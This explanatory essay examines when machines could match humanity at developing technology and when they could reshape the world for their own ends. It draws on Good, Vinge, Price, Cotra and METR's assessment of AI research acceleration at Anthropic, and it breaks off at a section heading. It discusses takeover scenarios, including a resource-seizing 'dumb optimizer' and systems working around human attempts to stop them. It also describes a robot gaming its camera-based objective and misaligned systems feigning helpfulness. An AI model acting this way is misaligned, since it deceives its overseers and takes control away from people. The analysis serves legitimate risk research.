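# When machines can develop technology as well as humans do, and when they could reshape the world for their own ends

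## What is the threshold, and where does the idea come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that require intelligence in people. Researchers have usually tracked its progress one task at a time, such as beating a chess champion or translating a page of Russian. Since the 1960s, though, some mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have argued that inventing new technology, including better machines, matters more than any other task. In their view, a machine that could invent as well as humans do would begin a new period of history, possibly one in which people no longer decide what happens to the planet.

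A short version of the argument dates from November 2012, when the University of Cambridge announced a proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to study technologies that could cause human extinction. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped found Skype. The university wrote that the critical point could come if machines matched people's ability to program computers and "develop their own technologies". Humans might then fall behind for good, leaving a machine with general intelligence to define the future. Price compared humans' position after that point with that of gorillas today, whose surroundings people manage for human convenience.

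In *Artificial intelligence*, an August 2012 article for The Conversation, Price and Tallinn explained why they picked out programming. They granted that computers had already overtaken people at chess, trivia games and financial trading, with little damage beyond the hurt pride of some grandmasters and a few market glitches, but they worried most about fields "critical to controlling the speed and direction of technological progress itself". Once computers program better than people do, they argued, technology will advance at the speed of silicon rather than the speed of human thought and conversation. They feared that such machines would be indifferent rather than hostile, since hostility, they noted, is an animal emotion.

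### Older statements of the idea

Alan Turing raised a related worry in 1951, in a passage that Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that even if people could keep it subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, turned the worry into an argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected the machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people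 need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The university repeated the line about the last invention in 2012 but left out the proviso. The omission matters because Good was acknowledging that a machine could be this capable and still not obey people.

Good's threshold is also higher than the Cambridge one. An ultraintelligent machine beats every human at every kind of thinking, whereas under the 2012 wording, computers only have to match humans at programming and invention. An argument that assumes Good's threshold has been met may not work if only the lower one has.

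In 1965 Good held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. Gray quotes the autobiographical note in which Good wrote this in *The human era is ending* (2023).

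Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the event a "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He meant a point past which existing models of the future stop working. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he listed other routes to such intelligence, including large computer networks and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought Good had described the runaway improvement in machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

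Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed, the computers of the early 1990s could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress might then level off, because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain it. Automated design is also central to the Cambridge announcement. Neither Good nor Vinge had much evidence beyond the logic of the case, and Vinge admitted to having "only analogies to point to" for what would follow the singularity.

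### Price's answer to the doubters

A sceptic can object that nobody can say when machines will have intelligence, because nobody can say what it is. Price (2013) tried to do without the word in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*. The title refers to a taxi ride in Copenhagen during which Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as of heart disease or cancer. Price was less pessimistic, but he thought the concern was sound.

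Price's case rests on three propositions. First, the level and general shape of human intelligence are an accident of biology, because evolution had to fit the brain through a birth canal, run it on a modest supply of food and build it by mutation from what already existed. Second, this intelligence makes humans who they are and accounts for their success. Price likens it to Mount Fuji, with hundreds of generations living on the mountain and dominating the country around it. Third, technology will probably provide ways past the biological limits, by altering human minds or by building machines with comparable abilities. The level of intelligence that humans have relied on would then no longer be fixed. Price did not claim to know what would come next, but he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humans would get through it in reasonable shape.

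People mostly dispute the claim about technology. Some find the concept of intelligence too unclear to argue about, and Price replied to them, "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Intelligence makes humans much better than any other species at controlling their environment. Anyone can ask, without defining intelligence, whether machines could do this even better.

Other doubters hold that minds differ from computers in some fundamental way. Price answered that even if they are right, and no computer ever writes philosophy or appreciates the sublime, someone still has to show that a machine without those abilities could not control the Earth more effectively than humans do. He repeated an example common among people who worry about AI, the "dumb optimizer". This could be an automated furniture factory that nobody expects to do philosophy, but that could raise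 its output astronomically by taking over resources that people depend on.

Price also gave a more direct answer, both to people who believe in a gulf between minds and computers and to critics who cite AI's record of broken promises. His first argument, the "blow to the head", is that biology has already produced intelligence from ordinary matter inside the skull, where scientists can inspect it. Anyone who understands how it works knows, in principle, how to do it artificially. In his second, the "blow from below", Price asked whether a machine could match the intelligence of a fish, or of an early mammal. Doubters who set a limit at any point must explain what biology did next that no machine could do, and Price had no idea what that might be.

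These replies establish less than they may seem to. The argument from the blow to the head shows that such machines are possible, but Price conceded that biology might already be at some maximum, or that people might be unable to work out its methods for the foreseeable future. The argument from the blow from below shifts the burden of proof but doesn't meet it. On AI's poor record, events have helped Price more than argument did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 AI systems had begun to write papers that passed academic peer review.

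The control criterion has a weakness too. Humans control their surroundings as a civilisation, with libraries, tools and trade, which no single brain could do alone. Price partly acknowledged this when he said that cultural inheritance may have helped to raise the mountain. A machine could therefore equal a human brain and still have much less control than humans do. The criterion is still better than arguing about intelligence, because people can observe and measure effects on the environment.

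### Two separate thresholds

Price's criterion concerns control of the environment, while the Cambridge sentence concerns programming and invention. The 2012 texts do not clearly separate the two. In their August article, Price and Tallinn wrote that by creating computers as intelligent as humans, at least in the fields that matter to technological progress, people risk "yielding control over the planet" to indifferent machines. The step from that level of intelligence to control of the planet needs an argument, and naming the two thresholds separately makes the step easier to see. The technology threshold is the point at which machines, without human help, can develop new technology as well as humanity can. The reshaping threshold is the point at which machines change the physical world on a large scale for ends that people did not choose and cannot overrule.

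A system could pass the technology threshold without passing the reshaping threshold. For example, it might be able to design anything, but only on request. Asked for a cheaper battery, it would return the chemistry, the factory layout and the plans for the machine tools, then stop until the next request. People would build the designs they wanted and ignore the rest. The world might change beyond recognition within a decade, but every change would result from someone's request. Even if a dictator used the system to subdue a continent, it would not have passed the reshaping threshold, because the dictator would be pursuing a human end.

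Machines could cross the reshaping threshold without inventing anything. They could dig up ore, smelt it and assemble copies of themselves from a fixed set of drawings. If they spread faster than people could clear them away, they would cover land that people wanted for something else, much as water hyacinth covers a lake.

The copying machines are the less likely of these two cases. Only people can invent, and they are working against a design that doesn't change, so the machines win only if they are very fast or people are very slow. The advantage of being able to invent is also the best reason to suspect a link between the thresholds, since a system that can develop technology can develop ways around whatever people do to stop it. Price's furniture factory is somewhere between the two cases. Its goal is simple, but it is ingenious enough to work out that seizing resources would serve that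 goal.

### Ends without consciousness

The reshaping threshold depends on machines having ends, as did Price's warnings to the press. He told the Associated Press that advanced technology could become a threat when computers start to direct resources towards their own goals, and *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) also quotes him on "machines whose interests don't include us". The argument does not require machines to have an inner life, although words such as "goals" and "interests" suggest one. A system's own ends are the outcomes its behaviour reliably steers towards when these differ from what its makers intended. For example, a cleaning robot might be trained to minimise the dirt that its camera detects. If it sweeps dust under the rug in house after house, and behind the sofa where there is no rug, then a spotless camera image is an end of its own.

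*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes a similar view, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to the paper, people can describe AI systems as agents to the extent that the systems adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals, without deciding whether they have mental states at all. Staufer and colleagues likewise use "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes.

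*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a difficulty for any such definition. It argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because neither a system's behaviour nor its internal workings settle whether it has a given goal or a more specific version of it. The robot might be steering towards a clean image, or towards a clean image while its owners are at home. The coarser description is enough for judging whether machines have reshaped a region, but it may not be enough for predicting what they would do in new circumstances.

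Good behavior does not settle the doubt either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that it becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objectives may behave helpfully when doing so serves those objectives. Establishing the "reliably" in the definition therefore requires evidence from many situations, including some in which the suspected end and the makers' intention would lead to different behavior.

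### How today's AI agents work

Most of the systems at issue in 2026 are AI agents built on large language models. A language model is a program that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. By itself, the model only produces output for someone else to use. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that turns the model's output into action.

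Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a fault in a program. The harness gives the model the request, a list of permitted tools and some relevant files. The model outputs a command, such as one to run the program's tests. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs another command, perhaps to edit a file. This repeats until the tests pass or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness also stores notes and files between steps. It may also check results, undo mistakes, or hold a risky command until a person approves it.

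Developers can improve either part. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose creators raised its scores substantially by redesigning the interface between model and computer without changing the model. Increasingly, developers also train the model itself to plan, use tools and recover from errors by having it practise in interactive environments. The resulting products are fairly general. Staufer and colleagues compiled an index of 30 widely used agents. To be included, a product had to work with little supervision, break a high-level objective into steps, make changes on a computer as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across different tasks.

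An agent's power to change the world depends on its permissions as well as its competence. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, observe that a model that reasons well may have no authority to act, while a weak one may hold broad credentials. They therefore assess the model together with its harness, its environment and the person or institution that delegates the task. They ask how much the system may change without approval, how long its objectives and permissions last, and how directly its actions reach live services or physical equipment. People can extend a system's reach in all these ways without making the model more intelligent. For example, in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, a common layer of driver software through which agents running on any model could find and operate programmable devices.

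## What would machines have to do to match human technological ability?

To reach the technology threshold, machines must match humanity as a whole, which is harder than matching any one person. An engineer who designs a telephone relies on chips, glass and solvents that other people know how to make, and could not learn to make them all in a lifetime. This dependence results from what anthropologists call cumulative culture, in which people copy techniques, occasionally improve them, and pass them on, until no one could work them out alone.

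A person working alone may be unable to invent even an arrow. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools, four of which they made only for this purpose. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) points out that such details are hard for anyone to work out alone, and that small errors can spoil the result.

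### Cumulative culture and the Tasmanian dispute

Henrich asked what happens to such skills when fewer people learn from one another. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By his account, the islanders had only about 24 tools in their toolkit when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to 15, and soon afterwards bone tools disappeared.

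To explain the losses, Henrich built a model in which each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, with a spread β, so a few learners surpass their teacher through luck or experiment, and everyone then copies the best of them. Average skill changes each generation by −α + β(ln N + 0.577). A larger group is more likely to produce someone exceptional, so skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

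The number of learners needed to sustain a skill rises steeply with its difficulty. If α is seven times β, a skill needs about 620 learners to survive, and if α is eight times β, it needs about 1,670. Henrich estimated that Tasmania, which had about 4,000 people at European contact, had about 800 active learners of a typical skill. With that many learners, the islanders would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

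Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the history. They argued that bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. They also doubted that people in small societies copy the best performer, since many studies find that they learn mainly from their parents. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, six found no link between population size and cultural complexity.

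Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents, which slows the change in skill but does not alter the critical group size as long as people sometimes copy someone more skilled. They also objected that several of the negative studies had counted local populations, when the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbours and trading partners. They cited supporting laboratory experiments but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

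Later evidence has not settled the matter. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 farming and herding groups. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which paper planes improved over the generations when each participant learned from one predecessor, and not when they could learn from two or four. The extra examples may have overloaded people's memory. The Tasmanian case is therefore too weak to support a law about population size. Both sides of the dispute accept the weaker claim that people get most of their techniques from others, which does not depend on the Tasmanian case.

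A fair comparison would therefore let machines work as a population too, with many AI agents sharing their results. Numbers alone might not help them much, because in Henrich's model the benefit of a large population (N) is multiplied by β, the variety in what learners do. A million copies of one program would gain almost nothing from their number if they all made the same mistakes.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

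Much of what people pass on is never written down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to tell anyone how he kept his balance. He thought this was more than a lack of words, because a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to something else, and loses their meaning when attending to the cues themselves.

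MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work, even with the physics textbooks intact.

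Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts how the bomb was built and copied. Before the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the design with measurements and a detailed description. With Stalin's full backing, Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

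Those four years are weak evidence on their own, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. The British case adds a little support. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the original project and produced a significantly different design, though Britain was short of money too. The most direct evidence comes from Mackenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American designers, who had programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States.

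A machine that had read every document on a technology could therefore still lack some of its makers' tacit knowledge. But this would not put the work permanently out of its reach. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, on his blog Cold Takes, notes that people know very little about how they classify images, such as telling a dog from a cat. Programs learn to do it from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. They need those examples, though, and there are far fewer records of what an experienced technician notices when a machine starts to sound wrong than there are photographs of dogs. A machine might have to practise on the equipment to get that knowledge.

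### A rising standard

The human ability that machines would have to match changes over time, because each advance tends to take more work than the one before. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one achieves. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each achieves less than an eighteenth as much by this measure. They also found research effort rising and productivity falling across many industries, products and firms.

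Machines that could do the work of the chip researchers of 1971 would fall far short of matching today's industry. To keep progress at its usual speed, they would have to supply as much effort as the industry does now, and then a growing amount.

### The steps from a problem to a product

Developing a technology involves at least eight kinds of work: choosing a problem, forming an idea, designing, experimenting, building, finding faults, producing at scale and passing the knowledge on. Machines doing this work unaided could start with the books, instruments and factories that people have already made, as any young engineer does. From then on, people could not supply any of the judgement, physical labour or corrections.

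A machine would have to be able to choose which problem to solve. A person could still ask it for a better battery, as customers ask human engineers, but "better" is too vague to work on. A battery that stores solar power overnight sits on a concrete floor, so its weight hardly matters, but its price and lifetime do. The machine would have to find this out, check what others had already tried, and decide that cheap storage was worth years of work and a slightly lighter battery was not.

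One idea for a new battery might be to replace lithium with sodium, which is much more abundant. Chemists have pursued this for decades, and they know the main problem is that sodium ions are larger and do not fit well between the layers of graphite that lithium batteries use. Another material has to hold them, perhaps a carbon with a more disordered structure. A machine would have to propose such materials, including some that nobody had described, and rank them, because a laboratory can test only a few of the thousands that look plausible.

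To design a cell around the chosen material, the machine would have to set the cell's dimensions. Thicker electrodes lower a battery's cost per unit of energy stored but slow its charging. The machine would have to settle dozens of such trade-offs together and specify how far each part could differ from the drawing before the cell became unsafe.

Next, someone has to run the experiments, which means weighing powders, mixing them into a paste, spreading it on metal foil, and sealing small battery test cells in a moisture-free chamber. The cells must last for perhaps 15 years, which is too long to wait for a result, so experimenters heat them to age them faster. They then have to judge whether heat causes the same damage as time, which is the hard part. A machine would need to control the equipment and to distrust results that looked too good.

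Building a full-size prototype battery brings problems that the small test cells did not have. Foil tears, seals leak, and a supplier sends coarser powder than last time. To build the prototype without human help, machines would need robots or other equipment that could handle such problems, and a way to get any parts they lacked.

Prototype batteries might work but lose a third of their capacity within a few months. The electrolyte might be breaking down, the electrodes might be cracking, or water might have got in. To find the fault, a machine would have to devise tests to distinguish these explanations, open some of the cells, and perhaps trace the problem to a storeroom door left open on humid days, a detail nobody would have put in the experimental record. Tacit knowledge matters most in diagnosing such faults, since an experienced technician may suspect the storeroom before being able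 to say why.

Production at scale is another problem. A process that makes ten good battery cells by hand may make thousands of bad ones when the coated foil is moving at tens of metres a minute, and a defect too rare to show up in a laboratory can start a fire once millions of cells are in use. Machines would have to design, run and repair the production line and keep its suppliers up to standard. They would not have to be able to maintain everything the factory depends on if people disappeared, as self-sufficient AI could.

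Finally, the next team needs to know what this one learned, including which ideas failed. Machines have an advantage over the weapons designers here, because a copy of a trained program keeps all its skills and isn't lost to retirement. But the copy may lack information about the quirks of a different factory. Exact copying also makes both α and β zero in Henrich's formula, so a skill neither decays nor improves, and any improvement would have to come from new experiments.

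The steps rarely run in this order. A fault in production can force a new choice of material, and a machine that could handle seven of the eight steps would still depend on people each time the work returned to the remaining one. Even if people did only the work that takes up a tenth of a project's time, and machines did the rest instantly, the project would go at most ten times as fast.

### PASTA

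Karnofsky's term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", covers AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up that advancement. It might be one system or many. Karnofsky imagined separate AIs that write papers, criticise blueprints or design manufacturing processes, with "manager" AIs to allocate the work and "judge" AIs to assess it. He preferred the term to "artificial general intelligence" because he thought a narrower kind of AI would be enough to transform the world. Computers already contribute to innovation, he argued, but the supply of human minds still limits it, and PASTA would remove that limit.

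The definition does not specify how large the speed-up must be, so by its wording a system that sped up progress by one per cent might qualify along with one that sped it up a hundredfold. It is also unclear how much physical work the definition includes. Karnofsky's examples are mostly desk work, such as writing instructions for experiments. If human technicians then mixed the battery paste, the system would match the examples but not the phrase "all of the human activities". Karnofsky acknowledged part of this problem in *The Most Important Century*, the collected Cold Takes series, where he listed "full automation" among the weak points of his case because he had not said enough about how complete the automation must be.

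In *Are We "Trending Toward" Transformative AI?* (Cold Takes, 2021), Karnofsky estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that something enough like PASTA to transform the world would exist by 2036, and about a 50 per cent chance by 2060. That description is loose enough that readers could accept both estimates and still expect quite different machines.

### Cotra's six milestones

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a more exact test in *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026). The test is how much a field's output would fall if every human stopped working in it. In farming the answer has always been 100 per cent. Modern farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but without people these would stand idle and everyone would starve, as they would have in the year 1000.

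A field reaches adequacy once removing its people would cut output by less than 100 per cent, so that machines could keep producing something, however little and however badly. Machines can be important to a field without being adequate. Cotra thinks harvests would drop by well over 90 per cent if farmers had to give up their machines, but those machines would produce nothing without people. The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines can add up to far more than 100 per cent, because people and machines need each other.

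Parity comes when removing the AI systems would slow a field more than removing the people would. People may still be better at many important tasks at that point. If progress fell by 60 per cent without the people and by 80 per cent without the AIs, for example, the field would be past parity but would still depend heavily on people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. Cotra compares this to chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a computer's play and costs money.

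Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which makes six milestones. Production includes chips, the factories that make them, the makers of the factories' equipment, and power stations. She chose these two fields because she expects them to determine how fast other fields advance.

Parity is the level closest to the technology threshold. It compares progress without the AIs to progress without the people, so it is the point at which machines alone would make faster progress than people alone. But the threshold concerns technology in general, and parity in AI research would not by itself enable machines to develop other technology, such as a battery. People might also lose skills after years of leaving work to AI, as the weapons designers could, and machines would then reach parity partly because humans had got worse. Comparing machines with what people could do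 before they came to rely on AI would avoid this problem.

### How a definition moves a forecast

Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, the time within which they think it has an even chance of arriving. In April 2026 she doubted that AI research had reached adequacy, though she would not have been very surprised if it had, and she expected it within a couple of years. She guessed that parity would come a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. If "a couple" means two, her forecast is about two years for adequacy, four for parity and five for supremacy, even though her view of how fast AI is improving is the same for all three.

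The choice of field moves the date further. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra places the production milestones after research supremacy. AIs would then learn physical skills from far less data, and the remaining task would mainly be to deploy them and build enough robots. Someone who doubts that this would happen quickly could accept all her research dates and still put the battery decades later.

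Some of these points may pass unnoticed. As Cotra says, no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just keep it going, so AIs could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. A laboratory could roughly test for this by keeping its staff out for six months and measuring what the AIs achieved, but it would lose work during that time.

### Equal results or human methods?

Cotra's levels depend only on output, so machines could reach them without working as people do. Karnofsky describes how the chess program Deep Blue followed rules people had written for rating positions, while AlphaZero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. Neither learned the game as a grandmaster does, but their wins still count. Similarly, a machine developing the battery could test 10,000 mixtures where a chemist would follow a hunch about three, and use a humidity sensor where a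 technician would suspect the door.

Results are the right standard for the technology threshold, because they determine how much a machine can change. But they are harder to judge in technology than in chess, where the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. A machine that designed one excellent battery by brute search might fail at a problem where each test took a year and cost a fortune. People could foresee that failure if they understood the machine's method. Otherwise, they would need to watch it attempt many different problems, including some that nobody had prepared it for.

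## How much of AI research and software invention do machines already do?

Machines are closest to the technology threshold in software, especially in AI research. Nearly all of this research happens on computers, so an AI agent can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again without anyone doing physical work. AI companies also have a strong motive to automate the research, because they sell the models it improves.

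Researchers call the handover of this work to machines AI research and development (R&D) automation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

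Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw easy problems before hard ones. An agent could sort the problems, change the training program, start a dozen small training runs, restart any that crash and plot the results by morning. But the researcher chose the question, and has to decide whether a one per cent gain in a small model justifies a test in a large one, which might cost millions of dollars.

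### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures on this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that in 2023 its staff had begun copying short pieces of code from a chatbot. By 2026 they were giving agents hours of work at a time, and the agents were passing some of it to other agents. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging is the step that adds finished code to a company's shared programs. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code, Tom's Hardware reported.

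Anthropic called its figure of eight times as much code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argued that if each line is as good and as concise as the older code, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Colleagues at METR disagreed with him.

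As a simple example of such a calculation, suppose research output is the square root of coding multiplied by everything else a researcher does, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. Eight times the code with the same amount of everything else then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The gain is smaller if the extra code is padded, or if much of it goes into tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. The argument therefore depends mostly on Kwa's assumption about quality, which counting lines of code cannot test.

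Two of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to measuring ability. On the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. In the other test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 the then-unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, according to Tom's Hardware. The code that Anthropic uses for real training presumably has much less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years tuning it. Still, the models found the improvements themselves, so this is a small example of invention towards a goal that someone else set.

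### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the work.

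METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigates that possibility. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details and the main results.

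METR's public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Since 1.4 lies outside the confidence interval around 1.9, the choice of models matters more here than statistical noise. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would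 not be surprising. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from released models alone, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and that the underlying rate did not change. The scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out that explanation. Outsiders who track only released products may therefore not notice an acceleration until months after it begins.

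### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Faster progress could have other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. One candidate is the reasoning model, which developers train to work through a long series of steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A better training method can speed up progress for a while even if people developed it without help from AI.

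METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, not 80 per cent of the research itself, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's share of it is about 0.7. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2, so losing AI would cut its pace by a little under 40 per cent. The loss might be greater at first, because staff have organised their work around the agents.

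Cotra's milestones also depend on how much would be lost by taking away the people, which is almost certainly far more than 40 per cent. METR found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. Anthropic is therefore probably still short of parity in AI research, the point at which losing the machines would set research back more than losing the people. In a forecast quoted by Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

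Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. A model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, since better methods get more out of the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all of the extra speed. If compute and methods contributed equally in the past, methods would now have to improve three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

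Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also use compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of each. With the same compute, doubling that progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the current multiple is about ten. She pictures a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is more useful than having ten colleagues, who have to wait for one another.

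Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra thought the two figures matched surprisingly well, but one of them comes from squaring a number, which magnifies any error in it. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, and compute and methods used to contribute equally, then methods are improving 1.8 times as fast and labour has grown by a factor of only about 3.2 (1.8 squared). METR's earlier research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The public evidence supports a large speed-up in researchers' work, but it is too imprecise to show whether the factor is three or ten.

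### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold anything that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress on algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose when they depended on something it could not show.

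Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, including the 80 per cent. They have some reason to, since METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. But it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

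The redacted evidence might not settle the question even if everyone could read it. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed.

### The lines that companies have drawn

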